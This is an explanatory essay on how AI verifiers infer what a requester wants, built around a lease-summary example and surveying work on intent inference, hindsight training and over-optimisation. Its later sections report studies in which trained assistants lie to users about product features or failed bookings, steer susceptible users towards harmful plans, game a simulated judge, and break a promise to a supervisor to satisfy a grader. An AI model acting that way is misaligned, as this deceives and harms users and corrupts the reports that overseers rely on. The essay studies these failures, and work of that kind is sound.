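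As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot correctly assumed that these people were trying to teach, but its model of how they would do it was not accurate enough to help.

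Part of the reason is that people vary, and the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in that simulation, so the participants must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

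In the lease example, the requester listed the rent, the term and the deposit, but not the exit penalty. Suppose the verifier starts with a 40% probability that the requester wants to reassure their mother, and that someone with that aim would always omit the penalty. A literal verifier assumes that people list whatever comes to mind, so it expects someone who wants to inform their mother to omit the penalty 80% of the time. A pedagogic verifier assumes that people choose their list carefully, so it expects the same person to omit it only 20% of the time.

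After seeing the list, the literal verifier assigns a 45% probability to the requester wanting reassurance, and the pedagogic verifier assigns 77%. Each verifier prefers the reassuring summary, which leaves out the penalty, once that probability passes about 54%. The literal verifier therefore correctly chooses the full summary, while the pedagogic verifier chooses the reassuring one. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mistake. The pedagogic verifier treats the omission as a decision, but the requester didn't know there was a decision to make.

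People often leave things out by accident. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which annotators who had to pass on complete instructions through a chat gave every detail only 34% of the time.

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) report in *When Contextual Inference Fails* that language models tend to fill in omissions as if the speaker had made them on purpose. They gave models instructions for stacking blocks that sometimes left out a colour or a number. The natural guess is that the missing detail matches the previous stack. This guess was always right for a reliable speaker, but wrong for an unreliable one in 8 of 12 incomplete instructions. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the natural guess 89% to 98% of the time with the reliable speaker. With the unreliable one, they still made it 70% to 92% of the time when it was likely to be wrong.

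In another version, the models could ask a question before building. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. The best strategy was to trust the reliable speaker and question the unreliable one, with whom the natural guess lost an average of 3.3 points and asking earned 5. But GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, Gemini asked each speaker about 12, and Claude asked one 8.5 and the other 9.5. Yet GPT-5.1 and Gemini had given clearly lower ratings with the unreliable speaker when they rated their confidence instead. A verifier built on such a model might detect that a requester often forgets details and still treat the next omission as deliberate. Newer models may do better, and real requests offer more clues than these instructions did.

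### Better predictions, worse inferences

A more accurate human model does not necessarily make the verifier better at inferring intent. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's moves much better than either one alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also constructed an example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring the goal.

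The original example uses abstract symbols, but it could describe nine past requests for lease summaries. Three people wanted to inform a relative and six wanted to reassure one, and each used one of three phrases. The first two rows below count the requests, and the other rows give the probability each model assigns to each phrase.

| | "Explain everything" | "For my mother" | "Keep it light" |
|---|---|---|---|
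| Requests meant to inform | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Requests meant to reassure | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, if the intent is to inform | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if the intent is to reassure | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if the intent is to reassure | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

We can score a model's predictions by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the nine phrases people used. Model 1 scores 64/19683 and Model 2 scores 16/19683, so Model 1 predicts the requests better, by a factor of four on this score.

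To measure inference, multiply the probabilities that a model gives to the nine true intents after seeing each phrase. Both models are certain and correct about "explain everything" and "keep it light", so only the three uses of "for my mother" matter. If both intents start out equally likely, Model 1 gives each a probability of 1/2, for a total of 1/8. Model 2 gives 1/3 to informing and 2/3 to reassuring, for a total of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, which is higher. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3 instead of 2, which would reverse the result.)

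Model 1's probabilities match the requests exactly, but it does worse than Model 2 because both models start by assuming that the two intents are equally common, when twice as many people wanted to reassure. Model 2's mistake about phrasing happens to compensate for this. If both models started with the right proportions, Model 1 would reach 4/27 and Model 2 would fall to 16/125, so Model 1 would do better. A verifier that is wrong about how common each intent is can therefore make worse inferences with a better model of how people write.

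A model can also get better at predicting a person by learning habits that have little to do with intent, such as how long their messages are or whether they say "please". This may be one reason training simulators to talk like users has helped so little with predicting users' verdicts.

### Hidden information and long-term plans

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning for the Alignment Forum, describe more ordinary ways to misread people, such as assuming that they know more than they do. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew this will conclude that they wanted a walk. In the lease example, a verifier that has read the whole lease may wrongly assume that the requester has too, and take their silence about the penalty as a sign that they don't care.

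Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a few small errors about how the plan works would make it the worse predictor. Training for predictive accuracy would then select the model that is wrong about what the person wants. Similarly, if a programmer accepts rough code because they plan to replace it the following week, a coding verifier could wrongly infer that they like rough code.

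Short records make errors in the inferred intent worse. Steinhardt and Evans point out that developers usually have brief snapshots of many people instead of long histories of a few. Snapshots make it hard to tell whether two people want different things or are at different stages of the same plan. Most preference-learned judges are trained on such data.

More data about one person doesn't always help either. In a simulation, someone has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a model that assumes people plan rationally is very confident that they don't care about the task. A model that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of this. When the person finally does the task, the first model drops its conclusion, but it only returns to roughly its starting estimate because it puts the whole sequence down to random noise. It had been confident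 and wrong, so a verifier can't treat its own confidence as a sign that its assumptions are right. (Whether a verifier should treat such delays as mistakes or as wants is a separate problem.)

### From robots to language-model judges

The theorems of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate are about inferring rewards from behaviour. A preference-learned judge comes closest to that setting, because the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts choices from scores, is itself a model of human choice. Its curve also flattens as the difference in scores, d, grows. The predicted choice probability σ(d) changes with d at a rate of σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.24 when people split 60 to 40 but only about 0.05 when they split 95 to 5. Lopsided choices therefore reveal little about exactly how strong a preference is.

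The reasoning behind Theorem 3 would therefore apply to a judge that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, if the comparisons varied enough to determine every weight and the choices all came from one requester. Pooled choices from people with different tastes don't have a single true θ*. Judges built on large language models don't meet the weighted-sum condition, since their scores depend on their parameters in much more complicated ways.

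Simulated users and judges with personas fit the theory less closely, because nobody fits a θ for them and their human model is whatever the language model has learned about how people express what they want. A bound like the one in Theorem 3 would apply only if their verdicts depended consistently on an inferred intent and the requester's recorded behaviour reflected every part of that intent that matters. Developers would also need to measure how far the model diverges from that requester in the kinds of cases it will judge.

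Matching the requester's past verdicts is not enough to show that a model reaches them the same way the requester does, as Krentsel and colleagues warned. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) compares the choices of people and language models and concludes that agreement alone can't show that the same mechanism produced them. One difference it reports is that people's sensitivity to price is unstable in a way that the models' is not.

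The warnings apply to verifiers more easily than the guarantees do. Theorem 2 assumes continuous actions, but a request can be worded in so many ways that a quirk about one exact wording would also barely affect the average divergence. The discounting result matters less for a judge that compares two finished answers, because there are no later steps to discount. The ranking from Milli and Dragan is the most general, since it holds whenever the requester and verifier share a payoff and each responds to the other as the proof assumes. But a language-model judge may not respond optimally to its own model of the requester, so the ranking is a reason to be cautious about reading meaning into omissions, but it doesn't guarantee that literal reading is safer.

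## Should the verifier predict what the requester would say or what would serve them?

A verifier could predict every one of its requester's verdicts correctly and still pass work that harms them. People sometimes approve of work because they have missed something, and a faithful simulation of them will miss it too. Developers therefore have to decide what a requester model should predict. There are three main options:

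- The *immediate verdict* is what the requester would say on seeing the work.
- The *hindsight verdict* is what they would say after learning how it turned out.
- The *purpose standard* is whether the work serves the requester's purposes, whatever they say about it.

In the lease example, the requester would probably approve the reassuring summary at first, because it covers everything they listed and they don't know about the exit penalty it leaves out. They would change their mind if their mother moved out early and had to pay, but not if she stayed for the full term. Yet they wanted her to understand what the lease commits her to, and the summary fails at that whether or not she ever pays. Hindsight can also be too harsh. The requester might blame a summary that disclosed the penalty if their mother read it, signed anyway and later had to pay.

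A verifier that perfectly simulated the requester's immediate verdict would approve the reassuring summary every time. That would still be a modelling error, and more data on how the requester reacts to summaries wouldn't correct it.

### Why complete knowledge of behaviour isn't enough

In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to work out what the person wants, and Christiano argues that it remains wide open.

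For the lease, the table would show that the requester approves the reassuring summary, rejects it if they have read the exit clause, and approves it again if a persuasive letting agent then tells them that nobody ever pays the penalty. It would not show which of these reactions are mistakes.

If the aim is to imitate an expert, the distinction doesn't matter, because a more accurate model is a better one. But a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces their blind spots too. Any improvement on their judgement has to come from a model of their mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't supply one, because it scores models on how well they predict behaviour, and two models can predict equally well but classify different behaviour as mistakes.

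Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about error have worked in narrow domains, such as driving, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. The lease example is somewhere in between. Nearly everyone would agree that not knowing about the penalty is ignorance, not a preference. People would agree less about how far a summary for a worried parent should favour reassurance over detail.

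### Behaviour fits any set of wants

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a theorem about a similar concern. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The person's behaviour is then π = p(R), and an observer who knows π has to infer p and R from it.

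The theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores R and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if we watch the person in more situations.

That planner is absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then

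−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The pair (−p, −R) explains the behaviour exactly as well as the true pair, and two minus signs hardly lengthen the program. On this explanation, the requester wants their mother to misunderstand the lease but fails so consistently that everything they do helps her understand it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some absurd explanations are simpler than the true one, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by fixed rules. Their evidence is informal, and they present part of it as a conjecture. The reversed explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture.

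### Assumptions and other evidence

They conclude that inferring wants requires *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't establish. An obvious one is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This excludes the reversed explanation but doesn't identify particular mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we assume only that the student is rational with some random error, we can't tell whether they wanted to finish earlier or later.

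Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from data. They trained neural networks on simulated agents moving around a grid, and assumed either that the agents were close to optimal or that their goals were known in some tasks. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the networks' inaccuracy reduced performance by much more than learning the biases improved it. The networks date from 2019, so the result reflects the methods of the time more than the merits of the idea.

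Armstrong is more optimistic in a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, where he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People infer each other's wants all the time and largely agree, for example that drunkenness impairs judgement, so they must share many assumptions, which an AI system could learn. A commenter objected that the assumptions are no easier to extract than the wants themselves. Armstrong agreed, but didn't think either task was impossible.

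Language models have probably learned many of these assumptions already, so a language-model verifier is unlikely to decide that the requester wants their mother to be confused. But shared assumptions help less when people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and that even one person's judgements differ when the questions come in a different order.

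A verifier could also look for evidence besides behaviour. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think Bob's hand is better. The call is the same in both cases, but anyone who could read the procedure in Alice's head could tell which is true. Developers can't read a requester's head, but they can ask for reasons, and explanations did help the judge in *PERSONAJUDGE*. An explanation is itself behaviour, though, so it helps only if we assume that people describe their reasons fairly accurately.

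Intervening can reveal some biases that observing a user's choices can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose the options are AI assistants, and the user recognises all good work but mistakes half of the bad work for good. An assistant that does good work 40% of the time will then seem to do so 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose assistants are as good as this user's seem, so no amount of data on the choices can distinguish the two users.

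Confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more as their confidence grows, is easier to expose. If the observer makes the user's favourite option fail repeatedly, a biased user tends to stay with it after an unbiased one would have given up. Deliberately giving a requester bad work would be hard to justify outside an experiment. But unlike the observer in the proof, a verifier can read the work as well as see the user's choices, so it might notice that someone keeps accepting summaries that leave out penalties.

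### The human simulator

Noticing an omission is useful only if the verifier's verdict reflects it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault that the owner watches through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and developers train a *reporter* to answer questions about what is happening.

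The reporter could turn out to be a *direct translator*, which reports what the system has worked out, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. If a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

Developers can train the reporter only on scenes that people understand, where the two kinds of reporter give the same answers. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the labels, such as having someone secretly tamper with the camera and then label the scene correctly. But a reporter that simulates a cleverer observer would also fit those labels, and would still miss any trick too advanced for that observer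 to understand. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published after a public contest for solutions, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but notes that a human simulator could earn this reward by adding random variation.

These are worst-case arguments, so they don't show how often training would produce a human simulator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call simulating a human a natural way for an agent to generalise. There is also evidence that models can contain information that their outputs don't reveal. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a study in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether a claim was true even when the text was misleading.

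A developer who has a verifier predict the requester's immediate verdict is deliberately building the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worry training will produce by accident. Such a verifier can process the whole lease, including the penalty, but has to leave the penalty out of its verdict because the requester doesn't know about it. The lease is an easier case than the vault, though, because the requester could check the exit clause once someone pointed it out.

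### Training on hindsight

In *Figuring out what Alice wants part I*, Armstrong suggests that regret is useful evidence about what people want, because it shows a difference between what they expected and what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a training method on a similar idea in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

They distinguish two ways to value a conversation with an assistant. Let s be the state of the world afterwards, z the person's state of mind, θ what they want, and EU(s, z; θ) the expected utility of what they go on to do. Then

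foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z; θ)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) · EU(s, z; θ)

Here b is the person's own belief about the world. P is the belief of a *world model*, a system that predicts outcomes, and w is the information it has. The two values differ only in whose belief they use. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant falsely tells them that a cheap television has it. This claim raises the foresight value, although the television hasn't changed.

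To compare the two, Liang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B play shoppers who needed a particular feature. Each shopper talked to the assistants of two stores, decided whether to buy one of three products, and chose the store that had served it better. The assistants could see product details that the shoppers couldn't. For immediate feedback, shoppers chose a store without learning whether the product had the feature they needed, while for hindsight feedback they learned this first.

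The researchers also calculated each shopper's *true utility*. It is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the shopper pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable option costs $1,438, the true utility is 0.77.

Training a Llama 2 7B assistant on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility. Satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility ended at −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight feedback led to lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18). Tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

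Inaccurate simulated shoppers probably don't explain this result. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the simulated shopper preferred the same store as the majority in all ten. Ten scenarios aren't many, and comparing against the majority leaves out differences between people. But the results suggest that a requester model can predict immediate verdicts well and still be a bad training signal for an agent.

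Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama 3 8B assistants with 200 people, half for each assistant. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about the products, decided what, if anything, to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product.

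| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for verifiers. Before people learned the outcome, they rated the two assistants almost equally, so even a verifier with access to their real ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served them much better. However, the participants were role-playing, as in the τ-bench studies, and the outcome was a simple fact that the researchers could reveal within minutes, which isn't true of most delegated work.

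### What the outcome simulation must leave out

The method works only if the assistant's claims don't change the facts the world model uses in its simulation. If its prompt included the conversation, a false claim about 8K resolution could lead it to simulate a television that has 8K resolution, and training would reward the lie again. Liang and colleagues therefore keep those facts independent of the conversation, so the assistant's message can affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the person does.

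A less accurate world model did only a little worse. When Llama 2 7B simulated the outcomes instead of the 70B model, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. But the outcome in these tasks mostly depends on whether a product has a feature, which is easier to predict than what happens to a tenant over a year.

Keeping the conversation out of the simulation removes the reward for giving people false beliefs, but an assistant can still gain by steering them towards choices that the world model overrates. In the lease example, a world model that assumes tenants always stay for the full term would never simulate the exit penalty, so the reassuring summary would always get a good hindsight verdict.

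A simulation that stops too early has the same effect. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation covers N steps, the later steps it leaves out can change the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

γ<sup>N+1</sup> × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 5.3 after 5 steps and 0.05 after 50. If each step is a month, a five-month simulation would miss a penalty that the mother pays in month eight.

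A requester who knows the outcome can still miss a failure if they don't learn about the alternatives. One simulated shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only a suitable model for $950, although another suitable one cost $770. The shopper bought the $950 model and would have learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that it cost $180 more than necessary. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of their method when shoppers learn only about the product they bought. The hindsight verdict is favourable even though the purchase doesn't fully serve the shopper.

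### The case for the requester's own verdict

The strongest practical argument for predicting what the requester would say is that developers can check the prediction by showing the requester the work and asking for a verdict. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) makes this comparison using real users' feedback and ratings. Simulators that learned users' hidden evaluations as well as their messages predicted ratings much better than prompted models of the same size. Training them on ratings alone gave the best feedback behaviour but the least realistic conversation, which is more evidence that talking like a user and judging like one are different skills.

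Hindsight verdicts are also testable, but they can take months to arrive, and many never do. The purpose standard is the hardest to test, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that someone's purposes can't be inferred from their behaviour without further assumptions. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model with the wrong assumptions can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

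The other argument is that a verifier judging what would serve the requester may take the decision away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. A verifier has less power, but it can reject work its requester would have been glad to accept. If the requester had known about the penalty and still wanted a reassuring summary, a verifier that insisted on mentioning the penalty would be substituting its own judgement for theirs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people partly construct their preferences, so the requester may not even have a settled preference for the verifier to discover.

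One compromise is to predict what the requester would say if they knew the relevant facts available to the verifier. In the lease example, the verifier would predict whether the requester would accept the summary after learning that it leaves out a penalty for moving out early. Developers can test this prediction by telling people about the penalty and asking whether they accept the summary. If the prediction is uncertain, the verifier can tell the requester about the penalty and let them decide. The verifier has to judge which facts matter, but it doesn't need a general theory of human error.

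Predicting what an informed requester would say would correct ignorance better than bias. A requester who underestimates the chance that their mother will move could learn about the penalty and still approve the summary. The verifier also chooses which facts to mention and how to word them, which can influence the answer. Most records of past verdicts come from people who knew only what they learned from the work, so developers would have to collect informed verdicts before they could train a verifier to predict them.

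## What happens when an agent is trained to satisfy the requester model?

A verifier will get some predictions wrong, whichever verdict it predicts. These errors may not matter much if a developer only wants to know the average quality of an agent's work, because scores that are too high on some outputs and too low on others mostly cancel out. The errors stop cancelling out when the developer uses the scores to choose between outputs, because an output with an inflated score is more likely to be chosen.

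### Choosing the highest score

Suppose an agent writes 100 summaries of a lease, and the verifier forwards the one with the highest score. Each score is the summary's true value plus a modelling error, and the two are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The errors average about zero across the 100 summaries, so a developer who looked only at the average score would find nothing wrong.

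The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. To find how much of that score is real, we can use

expected true value = score × (variance of true values)/(variance of true values + variance of errors)

Both variances are 1, so the winner's expected true value is half its score, about 1.77, and the other half is error. Choosing by score is still better than choosing at random, which has an expected value of 0, but an error-free verifier would have picked a summary with an expected value of 2.51.

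In this example, the true value keeps rising as the verifier gets more summaries to choose from, but only half as fast as the score. *Over-optimisation* is worse, because the score keeps rising after the true value has stopped. This can happen when a few outputs have very large errors. Suppose one summary in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the verifier, so that it scores 10 but has a true value of −2. The flaw adds only 0.012 to the average error, and a test on a few hundred random summaries would probably miss it.

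| Summaries to choose from | Winner's score, no flaw | Winner's true value, no flaw | Winner's score, with the flaw | Winner's true value, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −0.42 |

With the flaw, the highest-scoring of 1,000 summaries is worse on average than one picked at random, even though its score is almost twice that of the highest-scoring of 100.

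### Why more samples from one simulator don't fix this

A language model can give a different verdict each time it judges the same work, so a developer might average several verdicts. Averaging reduces the error that varies between samples, but not the error they share. Suppose half of the error's variance of 1 comes from noise and half from a bias that stays the same each time the simulator judges a given summary. Averaging k samples reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/k. With 10 samples, the highest-scoring of 100 summaries has an expected true value of 2.01, up from 1.77 with one sample. More samples can't raise this above 2.05, and at that limit the winning score is still too high by about 1.02 on average.

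Averaging can even make the result worse. In the original lease example, the verifier assigned a probability of 0.7 to reassurance, which was the wrong intent. If it sampled one intent and chose the best summary for it, it would choose the full summary 30% of the time, for an average value of 0.51. If it averaged many samples, it would choose the reassuring summary almost every time, and that summary is worth 0.3.

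Using several simulators helps to the extent that their errors differ. Ten simulators with unrelated errors would raise the winner's expected true value to 2.39. But language models with similar assistant training tend to share habits, such as being too cooperative, so ten of them would probably help less.

### From choosing to training

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of choice many times. The agent attempts a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more common. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 attempts early in training can therefore become the agent's usual behaviour.

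A simulated user also affects training through its replies, even if it doesn't grade anything. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how much damage this can do over a conversation of H turns:

|real return − simulated return| ≤ R<sub>max</sub> × Σ (H − i) · δ<sub>i</sub>

A *return* is the total reward the agent expects from a conversation, and R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward for one turn. The sum runs over the H turns, from i = 0 to H − 1, and δ<sub>i</sub> is how far the simulator's replies at turn i differ from a real user's. Early errors count for more because they can alter every later turn. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit.

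This is a worst case for a fixed agent. The formula measures δ in the conversations this agent would have with real users. Training changes the agent and therefore its conversations, so a simulator that was realistic with the original agent may not be with the trained one.

Wang and colleagues trained a small model to edit documents with a user's help. Its score for matching a reference document fell from 32.2 to 26.1 after training with a prompted simulator, but rose to 34.6 when the simulator was first fine-tuned on example conversations. The reward depended only on the final document, so the prompted simulator lowered the score only through the conversation. On maths tutoring, however, the agent's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 89.3% with the prompted simulator and to 91.5% with the fine-tuned one.

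The paper describes the fine-tuning as aligning the simulator with human behaviour, but a larger language model played the user in the example conversations. The results show that the choice of simulator can determine whether training helps, but not that the better simulator was more like a person.

### Adapting to one simulated user

An agent can also become too specialised in one simulator's way of talking. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They set the simulator's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, to 0.1 in one version and 1.0 in the other. The reward came from checking the final database, as in τ-bench.

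The agent trained with the less varied customer learned faster and earned higher rewards in training. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, its success on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned lower rewards in training, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first agent. The first agent showed no decline with DeepSeek-V3.2, its training partner, so a developer who tested it only with that model would have kept training past the peak.

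The flight-booking strategies that Schatzmann and colleagues trained with a crude simulated caller had the same weakness two decades earlier. The rise and fall during a single training run is new in *LOGIGEN*, and is the pattern expected from over-optimisation.

Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned to phrase its questions so that the customer gave extra hints. That may be right, but the reward curves don't prove it. The agent might instead have got used to a narrow range of replies and then struggled with unfamiliar ones. Either way, its training reward no longer reliably predicted how it would do with anyone else.

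A smaller experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared two sizes of simulator on retail tasks. Early in training, each agent outscored the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 points with the smaller simulator and 8.8 with the larger. Which simulator trained the better agent depended on who played the user in the test and on when training stopped. Each agent came from a single training run, and the test had only 34 tasks, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. But the results suggest that a larger simulator doesn't necessarily train a better agent.

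### When the simulated user is also the judge

In *LOGIGEN*, the agent still had to get the database right. An agent has more room to cheat if the simulated user also awards the score. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which the agent asks questions to work out the hidden twist in a story. During training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, both answered the questions and judged the agent's solutions. GPT-4o did both in the test.

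An agent trained with an existing method, UserRL, learned to submit very long answers, which could confuse the small model into revealing the twist or giving credit for a wrong solution. Its test reward was only 15.4% of its training reward. An agent trained with Behavioral Agentic Optimization, the method Yao and colleagues propose, scored lower in training but higher in the test, and its test reward was 57.5% of its training reward.

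The agent first learns from examples of how to track what it knows and plan its questions. The reward then includes penalties (the *regularisation*) for submitting consecutive answers without gathering information in between, and for reasoning for so long that the agent runs out of room before finishing.

Compared with tests without the penalties, both agents submitted far fewer guesses to the user, but only the larger agent's test score improved. The penalties cut the share of the larger agent's actions that were submitted answers from 87% to 29%, and raised its score from 0.081 to 0.113. For the smaller agent, the share fell from 91% to 30%, but the score also fell, from 0.077 to 0.067. The 57.5% figure is for the whole method, so we can't credit it to the penalties alone. Penalties like these also work only against bad behaviour that a developer has anticipated.

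### Manipulating a small share of users

The errors described so far affect every user in much the same way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that an agent can also learn to exploit only the users who are susceptible. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with prior safety training, on approval and disapproval from simulated users.

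In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Simulated users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the problem, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users described personal problems such as a temptation to use drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage such behavior because the users approved when it did.

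Most people wouldn't approve of such encouragement, so the researchers then made only a small share of the simulated users susceptible to it. Even when that share was 2%, the assistant learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earned it the most reward. Adapting to each user would be welcome if users gave better feedback, but Williams and colleagues warn that personalisation can turn into this kind of targeting.

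Attempts to prevent this behaviour had mixed results. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but began talking users out of making the booking. Adding standard safety data made little difference, even when it was up to 75% of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. The assistant that targeted 2% of users scored no differently on them than it had before training.

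The researchers wrote the susceptible users into the simulation, so the study can't measure how common such users are. They also didn't test the assistants with real people. Liang and colleagues later ran tests with real people on milder shopping tasks, where training on immediate approval also served people badly. The model in the 2024 study is very old by now, and more recent work has looked at whether stronger models go further and act on what they believe their grader wants.

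### Agents that aim at the grader

An agent that aims to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that aims to serve its user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. To distinguish the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs about graders and users. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy switches to the style its grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the user's. The documents have to cover both parties, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users share it.

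The researchers applied this to four snapshots from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that didn't include safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. Their choices between those other parties changed much less. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

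They then tried a conflict with higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using it.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

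In each case, OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference in the documents. The late snapshot was therefore more honest than the early one when it predicted that honesty would score well, and much less honest when it predicted that honesty would not.

The grader in this study is an automated code grader with planted preferences, not a model of a requester, so the results don't show an agent exploiting a requester model's errors. But they make such exploitation more worrying, because an agent that acts on beliefs about its grader can exploit any error it can predict, while one that only repeats what earned reward is limited to errors it came across in training. In the lease example, an agent with such beliefs might guess that the verifier overrates reassurance and leave out the exit penalty the first time it saw a lease with one.

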